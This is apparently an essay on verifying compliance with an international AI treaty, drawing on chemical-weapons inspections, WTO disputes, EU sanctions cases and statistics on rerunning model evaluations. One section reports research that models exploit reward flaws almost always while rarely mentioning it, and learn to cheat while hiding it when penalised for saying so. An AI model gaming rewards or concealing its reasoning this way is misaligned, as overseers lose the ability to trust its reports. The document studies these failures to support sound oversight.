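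The supporting evidence also has to be independent, as in Iran's case. A grader's mistakes could raise a true score of 20 to 27 in both a secret test and an open one, and the open test would then seem to confirm the secret one. Warnings from two governments may likewise come from the same engineer. The inspectorate should ask each government whether its information came from another government, and should not count the warnings as separate evidence if it gets no answer.

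Intelligence can be selective as well as false. State B may pass on one email that makes Model M look dangerous and withhold ten that make it look harmless. An inspectorate that accepts intelligence should ask State B for any contrary evidence, though it can't force State B to provide it.

### What a cleared expert can and cannot do

A cleared expert can examine a rented evaluation agent as well as the secret tasks, without revealing the agent's instructions to a competitor. A cleared expert is less useful when the evidence is intelligence, because State B may have given the inspectorate only a one-page note, and an expert who reads it will know no more about the source than the inspectorate does.

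A cleared expert also needs some facts that only State A has. The European Court of Human Rights considered a similar problem in *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), which concerned foreigners Britain had detained as suspected terrorists. Security-cleared lawyers could see the secret evidence on the detainees' behalf, but normally could not discuss it with them afterwards. The court accepted this arrangement only where a detainee knew enough about the allegations to give the lawyer useful instructions. It found the procedure unfair where the detainee had heard only general assertions and the decision rested solely or to a decisive degree on secret material.

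An AI treaty could adopt much the same limit, so that no finding of breach rests mainly on evidence that neither State A nor its cleared experts have examined. State A would also need enough information to help its experts, such as the dates and the general type of each task.

### Giving the state a summary

The best-known rulings on summaries of secret evidence concern an individual. In 2001, a UN Security Council committee put Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people it linked to al-Qaeda, and the European Union froze his assets without telling him what the evidence was. In 2008, the EU's Court of Justice annulled the measure as it applied to him, because he had had no chance to answer and judges could not review the reasons. The court left the freeze in force for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure.

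The EU sent Kadi a short summary of the UN committee's reasons, considered his reply and kept the freeze. In 2013 the court ruled against the EU again. The court accepted that security can justify keeping evidence from the accused, but not from the judges, who decide whether the secrecy is necessary. They then consider whether a summary would be enough, and how much less weight to give the evidence because the accused could not answer it. If an authority withholds its evidence from the judges too, they have to decide without it.

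The court also checked whether Kadi could have answered the summary. It found most of the allegations specific enough, but not the allegation that he had owned firms in Albania that passed money to extremists. The summary did not name the firms or the extremists, or say when this had happened. Kadi had replied in detail to the other allegations, and the EU had no evidence to rebut his replies.

State A could not rely on these judgments, which protected a person's rights under EU law. But a treaty could use the same test for a summary. Consider two that the inspectorate might write:

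The statement "Model M completed 27 long tasks without human help" is too vague. This version is specific enough: "In nine of the 27 tasks it completed, Model M entered a simulated company network and copied a file. The runs took place on 13 and 14 May. The grader checked only that the file had arrived."

State A can use the second summary to check whether the service was working normally on those days, and to object that a file's arrival does not show how the model got it. The company learns that the test includes breaking into networks, which it had probably guessed, but does not learn how to pass or fail any particular task.

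A summary is still a poor substitute for seeing the tasks. The inspector who wrote it based the finding on those tasks and believes they are sound, so a task that accepts wrong answers will look fine in the summary. A summary is more useful for State B's claim about the army. State A can offer to open a particular data centre if it is told that the stronger version is allegedly there, but it can only deny a general claim that "the army has access to advanced models".

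If State B never gives the inspectorate the evidence behind that claim, the inspectorate will be in as weak a position as the EU was in 2013. The inspectorate should therefore warn State B at the start that inspectors cannot accuse anyone using evidence that the people deciding the case are not allowed to examine. State B can then decide whether proving the breach is worth the risk to its engineer.

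## Repeating the test

State A's experts have read what they could but still suspect that Model M was lucky or that the agents set something up wrongly, so they ask for a rerun. Chemical weapons inspectors prepare for this kind of request when they collect evidence, by ensuring that the inspected state can keep some of it.

### Split samples and designated laboratories

Under the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, when inspectors request samples, the inspected state's own people normally take them while the inspectors watch. The state can keep a portion of every sample or take a duplicate. Inspectors analyse samples on site where possible, and the state can watch. If they send a sample elsewhere, at least two designated laboratories must analyse it, and the final report must describe their equipment and methods in detail. The state therefore has material for its own analysis and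 enough information to criticise the official one. The rules on samples don't cover what happens if the two analyses disagree, and an AI treaty should.

The head of the OPCW chooses the laboratories from a list. To join it, a laboratory needs accreditation to an international quality standard. It must also have entered at least three of the last five OPCW proficiency tests and got three As, or two As and a B, in its last three. Chemists have 15 days in each test to identify suspicious compounds in six samples, according to Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons*.

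The latest test ended in March 2026. The organisers had added seven chemicals to the samples, and OPCW (2026) reports that 12 of the 25 regular participants identified them all with enough supporting data for an A. A Hungarian army laboratory also reported all seven, but its data supported none of them, so it got a D. Participants had two weeks to comment on their results. Any laboratory that missed a chemical, or reported one that was not there, must explain the cause and its remedy before it can enter again.

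Designated laboratories that do badly face suspension or removal from the list, and the OPCW sends them no real samples in the meantime. OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 laboratories in 24 countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Iran, with four under suspension. According to OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, the organisation does not publicly disclose which laboratories work on a particular case.

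Nobody designates laboratories for AI tests. The closest equivalent is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that have tested the same models together to compare their methods. A proficiency test for such bodies could use a model whose abilities the organisers already know and a test design with planted mistakes, such as a grader that accepts an empty file. A laboratory would fail if it reported the expected score without noticing the faulty grader. Like the Hungarian chemists, it would also fail if it got the right score but could not support it with transcripts.

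### What to keep instead of a sample

The AI equivalent of a retained sample is a frozen copy, which has to cover both the system tested and the test itself. The company holds the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training produces), the hidden instructions, the safeguards and the software that runs them. The inspectorate holds the tasks, the evaluation agent, the test environment and the grader. If the grader is a commercial model, the inspectorate needs a preserved copy of it, because the supplier may withdraw the model before the case ends. Nobody can exactly repeat a task that relied on a live website, so the test environment should contain saved copies of any pages the tasks need.

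In some ways a model is easier to preserve than a chemical. It does not decay, and laboratories can test it repeatedly without using it up. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on an ordinary hard disk. But a thief can copy that disk and leave the original in place, and the weights may be the most valuable thing the company owns. This makes it hard to agree on who should keep them.

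| Who keeps the company's part | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company | The weights never leave its premises | It can "lose" the copy if a rerun would hurt it |
| The inspectorate | A rerun can start at once | One disloyal inspector could give the model to a rival |
| Both, under joint seal | Neither can change or run the copy alone | Either can block a rerun |

If the company keeps the copy, the treaty needs a penalty for losing it. For example, State A could be barred from arguing that the 27 passes were due to luck. The inspectorate can keep the copy if anyone can download the model, but few governments would let it hold their leading company's newest model.

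A joint seal could avoid the deadlock by adding a third key holder. The company encrypts the copy and splits the key into three parts, any two of which can decrypt the copy. State A, the inspectorate, and a neutral body such as a court each keep one part. If either State A or the inspectorate refuses to cooperate with a rerun that the treaty allows, the other can ask the neutral body for its part.

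### Exposing a substituted model

Whoever keeps the copy, the laboratory has to know that the copy is build 3.2 and not a weaker model. The treaty could require companies to calculate a fingerprint of each build's weights and settings on the day of release and send it to the inspectorate. Before a rerun, the laboratory would calculate the fingerprint again and compare it with the original. If anybody has changed even one weight out of a trillion, the fingerprints won't match. Every build needs its own fingerprint because, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out, developers often change a model between an outside test and its release.

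A match proves only that the copy is the file the company registered. The company could have registered one model and offered another to the public. To rule that out, somebody has to connect the file to the answers the agents received in May.

Secure hardware is one way to check that the rerun uses the same model as the public service. A protected part of a chip calculates and signs a fingerprint of the running model, and an inspector compares the signed fingerprints from the service and the rerun. Scher and Thiergart consider this mostly solved in principle but doubt that existing chips could withstand a determined government. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a method in which the company also records the intermediate numbers a model calculates while producing an answer. A checker picks a section of the model and recalculates it inside secure hardware. If the company has substituted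 a different model, the numbers will differ.

Other researchers want a mathematical proof that reveals nothing about the weights. Until recently, this was too slow to be practical. One earlier system would have needed an estimated 23 days of preparation and 18 days of proving for a 2,000-token answer. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to produce a proof for models in ordinary commercial use that anyone could check on an ordinary computer. The proof would show that the registered weights, hidden instructions and settings produced a particular answer, within a small published tolerance for error.

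An early rerun would probably depend on guards and locked doors instead. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends small computer clusters that both sides can physically secure, but lists them among the things that still need to be built.

### Why two runs of the same model differ

A laboratory that gives the frozen copy the same 100 tasks may well get a number of passes other than 27. Some of the variation is deliberate, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token and most services then draw one at random. A formula generates the random numbers from a starting number, called a seed, so a laboratory that reuses the seed gets the same draws.

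A state that repeats the test with the same seed may still get different answers. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes the random draws from rounding, a less familiar cause that setting a seed does not remove. Rounding can make a result depend on the order of addition. For example, a computer that keeps three digits rounds 1.00 + 0.004 to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01.

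In a commercial service, the order depends on how busy the servers are. They process several users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chips divide up the sums. Horace He explained this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post on *Connectionism*, the blog of the American AI company Thinking Machines. Willison (2025) quotes his conclusion that varying load is the main reason nearly all such services give inconsistent answers. What Model M wrote in May therefore depended slightly on how many other people were using it at the time.

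Tiny differences can change which token a model picks when two are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a model choosing between "know" and "have". In one run "know" was ahead by about six percentage points, in another "have" was ahead by 0.01, and the two answers diverged after that word. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites He's finding that one model produced 80 different answers when given the same prompt 1,000 times with no random draws.

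The effect on a score can be large. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, again without random draws. One model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points on a short set of competition mathematics problems and about one point on a larger set. The variation almost disappeared when they used more precise arithmetic. For tests with random draws, they advise running the test several times and publishing a margin of error.

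Engineers can now make a model's output exactly repeatable on the same hardware. Software published by He's team adds the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running models, built on that software. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) opposes making models fully repeatable, accepting that it is possible but stressing the drawbacks.

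On long tasks, scores can also vary with the computer that the model works on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the computer's configuration can change scores by several percentage points. The experiment ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that AI agents carry out by typing commands, with six allowances of computing resources. According to ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations*, agents scored six points higher with the most generous allowance than with the least generous. Extra resources mainly prevented crashes, up to about three times the specified amount. Beyond that, they let agents solve tasks that they could not solve with less.

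For State A, six points would be the difference between 27 and 21. A rerun on smaller machines could therefore lower the score without showing that the original was wrong. Anthropic's remedy was to run the tasks with ample spare resources and then choose an allowance that did not affect the scores, and Terminal-Bench adopted it for version 4.0 of its test. The inspectorate should do this before its first test and keep the chosen settings in the frozen copy.

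### Old seeds and new seeds

Reusing the old seeds can show whether the frozen copy wrote the May transcripts. The laboratory can do this without repeating the tasks. It gives the copy a prompt from a transcript and Model M's answer, then checks which token the copy would have chosen at each point with the same seed. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched when the model and settings were the same. They could almost always detect a compressed model from 300 tokens, and a transcript of a day's work contains far more.

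Before the comparison, the laboratory has to replay answers from machines it trusts to decide how much mismatch to allow. Even so, for one of the models tested, a slight change in how randomly it chose words was hard to distinguish from the ordinary differences between two types of chip. The method also works only if the company has saved the seeds, so the treaty would have to require that.

To find out whether Model M was lucky, State A needs a rerun with new seeds. If the laboratory uses the old seeds and reproduces every calculation exactly, it will get the same 27 passes. The rerun should also use the frozen copy rather than the public service, because the company may have found the tasks in its logs.

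### How much luck there could be in 27 out of 100

The notice's 95% range of 19% to 36% includes the 20% limit. To get a rough version of the range, multiply the pass rate by the failure rate, divide by the number of runs and take the square root:

√(0.27 × 0.73 ÷ 100) = 0.044, or 4.4 percentage points

Adding and subtracting about two of these from 27% gives a range of 18% to 36%. The Wilson interval, a slightly more accurate formula, gives the notice's figures. The range covers the underlying pass rates that are reasonably consistent with a result of 27.

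Two tests of an unchanged model with a pass rate of about 25% would differ by five or more nearly half the time. A rerun that gives 22 would therefore neither overturn the finding, as State A will say, nor confirm it because 22 is still over the limit, as the inspectorate will say. Only more runs can narrow the range. If Model M kept passing 27% of the time, the range would be 21% to 34% after 200 runs and 23% to 31% after 500.

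Like the notice's range, these figures allow only for chance, and they overstate it if some tasks are much easier than others.

### Three requests that sound alike

"Run it again" can mean three things, and State A should be clear about which one it wants.

| Request | What it can expose | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| The same test by the inspectorate | Luck | The inspectorate's own mistakes, bad tasks, a bad grader |
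| The same test by another laboratory | Luck and mistakes in the set-up | Bad tasks, a bad grader |
| A different test of the same rule | All of these | Any difference in difficulty between the tests |

Repeating the test at the inspectorate is quick because the equipment is already there. This is enough if State A's only complaint is that the range includes 20%. But if the team accidentally gave Model M twice the permitted time, it may well make the same mistake again.

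Another laboratory has to build its own environment, and doing so brings such mistakes to light. When the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes tested one model together, they ran it on two software platforms, helped each other debug the code and compared their methods. The first lesson they listed was about the effect of small differences in method. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the cybersecurity tests in a later exercise on agents. Epoch AI publishes Terminal-Bench scores for each pairing of a model with the software that lets it use a computer, because that software can change the result. The second laboratory should therefore start with the inspectorate's exact agent software and settings. If it gets a different score, it can change one thing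 at a time until it finds the cause.

A different test is the only one of the three that can expose tasks that accept wrong answers. Veerpalu's second sample was also over the limit, but this didn't show that the limit was sound. Somebody must first check that the new set of tasks is about as hard as the old one, as with a reserve of tasks that State A may see.

A compromise that takes less work is to keep the tasks and repair the known faults. The coding software company Cursor reran two public tests after removing the history of code changes, where models could find solutions, and blocking most internet access. By Cursor's own figures, the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on one of the tests, SWE-bench Multilingual, differed by 9.1 points from its score in the standard environment, while that of the older Opus 4.6 differed by less than one point. This suggests that the same loophole can affect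 one model's score much more than another's, so the inspectorate has to run Model M again rather than apply a standard deduction.

### How many accusations would be false

Luck and faulty tests matter more when real breaches are rare. In an invented example, the inspectorate tests 600 models a year, and three of them are over the limit. It detects 90% of real breaches and wrongly accuses 1% of the models that comply.

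| Stage | Real breaches reported | False alarms | Share of accusations that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the original test | 3 × 90% = 2.7 | 597 × 1% = 5.97 | 2.7 ÷ 8.67 = 31% |
| After an independent rerun | 2.7 × 90% = 2.43 | 5.97 × 1% = 0.06 | 2.43 ÷ 2.49 = 98% |
| After a rerun that repeats four-fifths of the false alarms | 2.43 | 5.97 × 80% + 1.19 × 1% = 4.79 | 2.43 ÷ 7.22 = 34% |

A test that is right 99% of the time about innocent models would produce about two false accusations for every true one, because there are 199 innocent models for every guilty one. Rerunning the test would remove almost all of the false accusations if its errors the second time are independent of those the first time.

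In the last row, four-fifths of false alarms come from the test itself, for instance from a grader that accepts wrong answers. The rerun uses the same grader, so these false alarms recur. The rerun removes nearly all of the remaining fifth, 1.19 a year, which arose by chance. The share of accusations that are true rises by only three percentage points, even though an inspectorate could now describe every remaining accusation as "confirmed".

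A different test should do better. If it repeated only a tenth of the false alarms and still detected 90% of real breaches, 79% of the remaining accusations would be true. State A should therefore ask for a different test, or at least a repaired one, if its experts have found suspicious tasks.

The percentages depend heavily on how common breaches are, which nobody can know in advance. With 30 real breaches among the 600 models instead of three, 83% of accusations would be true before any rerun. The strength of the result also matters, because a model that passed 60 of 100 tasks is much less likely to have been lucky than one that passed 27.

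Reruns also clear some guilty states. In this example, they reduce the share of real breaches the inspectorate detects from 90% to 81%. That is one extra missed breach every three or four years, which could be serious if the model is dangerous enough.

### Who chooses, and who pays

State A should choose which of the three requests to make, because it knows what it is disputing. Otherwise, an inspectorate that wanted to protect its finding could keep offering to repeat the same test with the same grader.

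Neither side should choose the laboratory. The chemical convention gives that choice to the head of the OPCW, but in State A's case the head of the inspectorate has just signed the accusation. A random draw from the designated laboratories would be safer, excluding any in State A or in a country that supplied evidence against it. Under the convention, a state can object to an inspector in advance, but can't have anyone removed from the team once it has notice of an inspection. The same rule would work for laboratories, so State A could strike some off its list each year, but not after an accusation.

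The inspectorate should pay for one rerun by another laboratory in every contested case, since it is making the accusation and a small state may not have the money. State A could pay for further reruns and get its money back if the result overturned the finding. A rich state could afford more reruns, so the treaty also has to limit their number.

### Fixing the number of reruns and the pass mark

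Suppose Model M's true chance of passing each task is 27%, and State A can keep asking for reruns until one scores 20 or below, which it would then publish. The chance that at least one rerun scores that low is about 7% with one rerun, 30% with five, and just over half with ten.

The inspectorate can abuse repetition too. A model with an 18% chance of passing each task complies with the treaty, but it has a one-in-four chance of passing more than 20 tasks in any one run. If the inspectorate can test it five times and report only the highest score, the chance of an accusation rises to about 77%. Every rerun should therefore count toward the result, and both sides should know the number of reruns before the first one starts.

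The original 27 should not count towards the new total. The inspectorate tests hundreds of models and accuses only those with high scores, some of which are high by chance. Including the original 27 would therefore bias the new result upwards.

The treaty could provide, for example, that two laboratories each run the 100 tasks twice, with new seeds, and that the finding stands if Model M passes at least 97 of the 400 runs. A model exactly at the 20% limit would pass that many only about 2% of the time, while a model with a 27% chance of passing each task would do so about 90% of the time. If each laboratory can do 20 runs a day, the test takes ten days. The treaty should also require the laboratories to look for a difference in their set-ups before anyone uses either result if their totals are 18 or more apart out of 200, which would happen by chance only about 4% of the time.

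The inspectorate may object that a pass mark of 97 rewrites the treaty, because it is just over 24%, not 20%. But if 81 passes were enough, a model exactly at the limit would fail nearly half the time. How sure the judges need to be is a separate decision, but the negotiators have to express it as a number before anyone knows which side it will help.

A high pass mark mainly helps models that are slightly over the limit. A model with a 22% chance of success at each task would reach 97 only about 15% of the time. The laboratories would need about 4,600 runs to catch such a model nine times out of ten while giving a model at the limit the same protection. At a combined 40 runs a day, that would take nearly four months.

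## Getting an explanation from a human inspector

A rerun can show whether Model M's results were due to luck, but not why the inspectorate counted a particular run as a pass. To learn that, State A has to question a person, and the obvious choice is the inspector who read the transcripts of the 27 passes and signed the finding.

### What an explanation has to do

*Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) makes recommendations for American government agencies that use automated systems to make decisions about people. It points out that "explanation" may mean one thing in AI research and another in law. An AI researcher who asks why Model M passed task 41 may want to know which of the model's calculations led to its answer. A lawyer wants to know why the inspectorate treats the run as a pass. Nobody can fully answer the researcher's question about a modern model, but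 the inspectorate can answer the lawyer's, because people chose the tasks, the grader and the scoring rule.

A useful explanation for State A would:

- link the finding to the record, so that "Model M completed task 41" comes with the lines of the transcript that show it
- give a reason for each choice that State A disputes, such as counting the eight shortcuts as successes
- answer State A's own account of what happened
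- name the person responsible, who can then take questions and cannot blame the software

Landau and colleagues list several ways an automated decision can go wrong. The software may not reflect the law, the data about the case may be inaccurate, or a person may misread an unclear recommendation from the machine. An explanation that only repeats the score does not help State A find out which of these happened.

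Naming the inspector is risky, because a hostile government could threaten them or their family. The WTO keeps the opinions of individual panel members anonymous in its reports on trade disputes. But the inspector is a witness whom State A needs to question, not a judge like the panel members. The inspectorate could give the name to State A and the judges and keep it out of anything it publishes.

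### What the inspector can truthfully say

The inspector did not run the tests or watch them, so an honest statement has to be narrower than "I found that Model M completed 27 tasks". It might read:

> I did not run these tests. Between 18 and 29 May I read the transcripts of the 27 runs that the grader passed, and I marked each run before I looked at the grader's reasons. I disagreed with the grader about task 12, and my note is in the record. I did not read the other 73 transcripts. I checked that the fingerprints of the log match those on the outside computer. I do not know why Model M chose the methods it used.

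Reading the transcripts at three hours each would take ten working days of just over eight hours. If the computer's records show that the inspector had the files open for nine hours in total, an average of 20 minutes each, the statement is probably untrue.

The time an inspector spends on a review does not prove that they paid attention, and people tend to defer to a machine's verdict. The inspectorate could test for this by secretly adding five failed runs to those the inspector reviews, each falsely marked as passed by the grader. An inspector who notices half of such errors has a 19% chance of catching at least four of the five, compared with 92% for one who notices nine in ten.

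The inspector should also give the grader some deliberately bad work, such as an empty file, and see whether it passes. After these checks, a signature means that a trained person looked at the evidence and agreed with most of it, rather than only that somebody relayed a computer's report of 27 passes.

### How far to trust an explanation written by an agent

The evaluation agent can write a fluent account of the whole test in seconds, and the grader has already written a reason for each verdict. However, these explanations do not always reflect what produced the result.

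In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether AI models' written reasoning accurately reports what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one of the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, so an accurate account of its reasoning would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. The researchers also trained models in environments with a flaw that rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six environments their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

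Another Anthropic team traced the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku while it added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the size of the answer and another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked how the model had got 95, its explanation was the school method of carrying the one, which is correct but was not the method it had used.

Later results are more encouraging for difficult tasks. In August 2025, METR gave models hints they could use only by working something out, and their written reasoning nearly always showed them doing so. OpenAI researchers reported in *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025) that software caught misbehaviour much more often when it could read a model's reasoning as well as its actions and answers. But Bowen Baker and colleagues, also at OpenAI, had found earlier that year that a model penalised in training for writing about cheating can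 learn to cheat without mentioning it. A supplier that trained its grader to give reassuring explanations might accidentally get a similar result. The models in these studies are now old, so the percentages may not apply to the grader in State A's case.

The inspectorate can still use an agent's explanation as a guide to where to look. Suppose the grader's explanation for passing task 41 is that "the repaired program gives the right output". The inspector can run the program, and if the output is right, that supports the pass regardless of the grader's real reason. A claim about the agent's own conduct, such as "I restarted the run because the server had crashed", deserves little weight until somebody finds the crash in the server's log.

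Admissions are more useful than denials. If Model M wrote that it would look for the answer in a forbidden folder, it very likely took a shortcut, but it may have looked there even if it never mentioned the folder.

### The debriefing after a chemical inspection

Under the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, chemical weapons inspectors must end each inspection by meeting officials of the state and the people responsible for the site to go through the preliminary findings and clear up anything ambiguous. The head of the team signs the written findings, and the state's representative countersigns to show that they have seen them, not that they agree with them.

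After an ordinary inspection, the inspectors have 10 days to write a factual report, and the state can attach written comments. If doubts remain, the head of the OPCW must ask the state to clarify them, and must inform the Executive Council if the state cannot.

The inspectors can question staff at the site, and the state can object that a question is irrelevant. If the head of the team insists, the team submits the question to the state in writing, and any refusal to answer can be noted in the report. State A needs the same arrangement in reverse, so that it can question the inspector and have any refusal recorded in the report.

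A debriefing is most useful while the evidence is fresh and before the inspectorate has publicly committed to a conclusion. After a surprise test, the inspectorate could hold one within a week of the notice, once State A's experts have had a first look at the transcripts.

### Written questions and draft rulings in trade disputes

The WTO's dispute rules offer a slower, more formal template. Its panels, usually of three people, can question either government at any time, at a meeting or in writing, and the other side sees the replies. They can also consult outside experts. If a panel sets up a formal expert group, the group must send its draft report to both governments for comment. Officials of those governments cannot serve in the group, and their citizens normally need the consent of both sides. The experts only advise, and according to the WTO's index of past rulings, a panel may not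 leave legal classification to them. An inspector could likewise explain what Model M did in task 41, while the judges decided whether that broke the treaty.

Interim review comes near the end. The panel sends both governments its summary of the facts and arguments for comment, then a full draft with its conclusions. Either side can ask the panel to reconsider specific points and to hold another meeting about them, and the final report must discuss the arguments made at this stage. The suggested timetable allows two weeks for comments on the summary, one week to request a review of the draft and two weeks for the panel to complete it.

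State A would benefit from a similar stage. An error about task 41 is easier to correct in a draft finding than in a final one, and the inspectorate would find it harder to ignore State A's objections if it had a duty to discuss them. Five weeks is a long time if the model is dangerous, but the inspectorate could shorten the stage by limiting it to the disputed runs.

### Experts who had already taken a side

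In 2008, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that a panel had chosen the wrong people to explain the science. The EU, then called the European Communities in the WTO, had banned meat from cattle treated with six growth hormones. After the WTO ruled against the ban in 1998, the United States and Canada imposed trade penalties. In 2003, the EU adopted a new law based on new studies and argued that the penalties should end.

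The panel consulted several scientists, including Jacques Boisseau and Alan Boobis. Both had belonged to JECFA, an international committee on food safety that had evaluated the same hormones. Boisseau had chaired its 1999 session, and Boobis had helped write the reports of that session and the next. In its new studies, Europe rejected JECFA's approach and called some of its data outdated. The panel nevertheless asked the two men whether those studies showed a health risk, and relied on their answers.

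In *US/Canada – Continued Suspension* (2008), the WTO's Appellate Body held that consulting the two experts had denied Europe due process, because they would naturally tend to defend work they had taken part in. Boisseau had in fact used JECFA's safety limits as the standard for judging Europe's studies. The Appellate Body did not question either man's qualifications, and it expected experts to hold strong views.

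The panel had defended its choice by arguing that JECFA decides by consensus and that scientists regularly review work that contradicts their own. The Appellate Body rejected both arguments, reasoning that people who join a consensus usually identify with it and that the panel had asked the two men for much more than an account of JECFA's work. It also rejected some of Europe's complaints. For example, Boobis had received money from drug companies, but Europe had not shown that those companies had any link to makers of the hormones.

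The ruling makes good experts harder to find, as the Appellate Body recognised. The same would be true in AI, because few people can judge a test of long tasks, and many of those who can have written one. A treaty could let the designer of the 100 tasks appear as the inspectorate's witness, but not as a neutral adviser to the judges. The signing inspector should have the same role.

This conflict can also arise with software. If State A disputes the grader's verdict on task 41, the judges should not use another copy of the grader to review it, because the copy would probably repeat any mistake.

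### Inspectors who disagreed about Douma

On 7 April 2018, dozens of people died in Douma, a rebel-held Syrian town near Damascus. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission investigated and reported on 1 March 2019 that it had reasonable grounds to believe a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used as a weapon. Syria and Russia denied that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons and accused rebels of staging the attack.

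Two OPCW inspectors also disputed the report. One of them, Ian Henderson, had written an assessment of two gas cylinders found in Douma, and thought they were more likely to have been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. A group of critics published his assessment in May 2019. Al-Bab (2019), a blog on the Middle East, notes that the official report had not mentioned it.

Brendan Whelan, who helped draft the mission's interim report, objected that the final report left out toxicologists' opinions. According to Maté (2026), in *‘Highly Protected’*, German military experts told the inspectors in June 2018 that the victims' apparently immediate deaths and rapid foaming at the mouth did not fit chlorine. Maté is a firm supporter of the two inspectors. He quotes an OPCW legal filing confirming that the report omitted detailed information from toxicologists, but the quoted passage does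 not give their conclusions.

A panel of critics complained in Courage Foundation's *Analytical Points* (2019) that witnesses had given two opposing accounts, but only the one that supported a chemical attack had contributed to the conclusions. The panel also said that the mission had interviewed twice as many people in another country as in Damascus, and that many inspectors had taken no part in the later work.

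OPCW replied that Henderson and Whelan had seen only part of the evidence. According to OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), Henderson supported the mission but was not a member of it. He lacked access to some of what it gathered, including witness interviews, laboratory results and the work of three independent experts on the cylinders. Whelan stayed at the command post in Damascus because he had not finished his field training. He agreed in writing to the published interim report and left OPCW in August 2018, before the mission did most of its analysis.

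The investigators found that both men had seriously breached confidentiality, but did not find that either had given the assessment to the website. Both had refused to cooperate. The investigators were examining leaks, so their findings do not settle whether Henderson was right about the cylinders.

Whelan later challenged his censure at an employment tribunal of the International Labour Organization. The judges agreed that the OPCW had not followed due process and awarded him 20,000 euros, according to Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026). They did not rule on what happened in Douma.

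A separate OPCW team had meanwhile looked for those responsible. Its report came out on 27 January 2023, and Oñate (2023) presented it in *Briefing to the Members of the United Nations Security Council*. The team concluded that the attackers had dropped two cylinders of chlorine on two apartment buildings and killed 43 people, whom the team could name (OPCW, 2023). It found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian government was responsible (UN News, *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack*).

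The team said it had looked into the alternatives suggested by Syria and other governments and found no concrete information to support them. It also consulted a toxicologist, who thought the victims' symptoms were broadly consistent with very high concentrations of chlorine. Maté objects that the toxicologist considered only selected witness accounts, not the foaming visible in videos.

The 2023 finding rests on more evidence than either dissenter had, so it is the more reliable account of what happened. But OPCW could have avoided much of the dispute. Al-Bab (2019) reports that its head, Fernando Arias, encouraged "serious and professional" debate among inspectors and saw nothing irregular in their disagreements. If so, the 2019 report could have summarised Henderson's assessment and the toxicologists' advice, and explained why the mission disagreed. Readers could then have seen which evidence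 each side had. Instead they learned about the disagreement from leaks, and many began to ask what else OPCW had left out.

### When there are no inspectors to disagree

If one of three trained inspectors doubts that Model M completed task 12, the pass is less certain than one that all three accept. How much less certain depends on what the doubter had read and whether anyone has answered the doubt. State A should therefore get the dissenting note, any reply to it, and a list of what each inspector had seen.

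When AI agents do the work, there may be no dissent to record. An inspectorate could run three copies of its grader and report that they agreed, but their agreement would be weak evidence that the grade was right. If each grader wrongly passes 10% of failed runs, three copies that make identical mistakes would all pass the same 10%, whereas three independent graders would all pass only 0.1%.

Graders from different companies would be better, though not fully independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared many models and found, in one set of results, that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

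The inspectorate could use two graders from different suppliers and have two people separately mark every run on which the graders differ, plus a random sample of those on which they agree. It should publish how often the graders differed and keep both sets of reasons. It could also instruct a third agent to argue State A's side of each pass. Because that agent would object on demand, its objections would not be evidence of how doubtful a run was, but they could help a human reader find a weak spot. None of this fully replaces an inspector who knows the case and is willing to tell a superior that the finding is wrong.

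### What a teacher and a phone customer could demand

Courts have already considered, in cases about individuals, how much explanation an automated decision requires. Houston's school district used a private company's software to rate teachers by their estimated effect on pupils' test scores, and it could dismiss those with low ratings. The company kept its method secret, so teachers could not recalculate their ratings. The district also would not correct one teacher's rating alone, because a new analysis could change everyone else's.

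In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial. He accepted that the company could keep its secrets, but said that if the secrecy made a fair challenge impossible, the remedy was for the district to stop using the scores in this way. The two sides settled later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores that nobody could verify.

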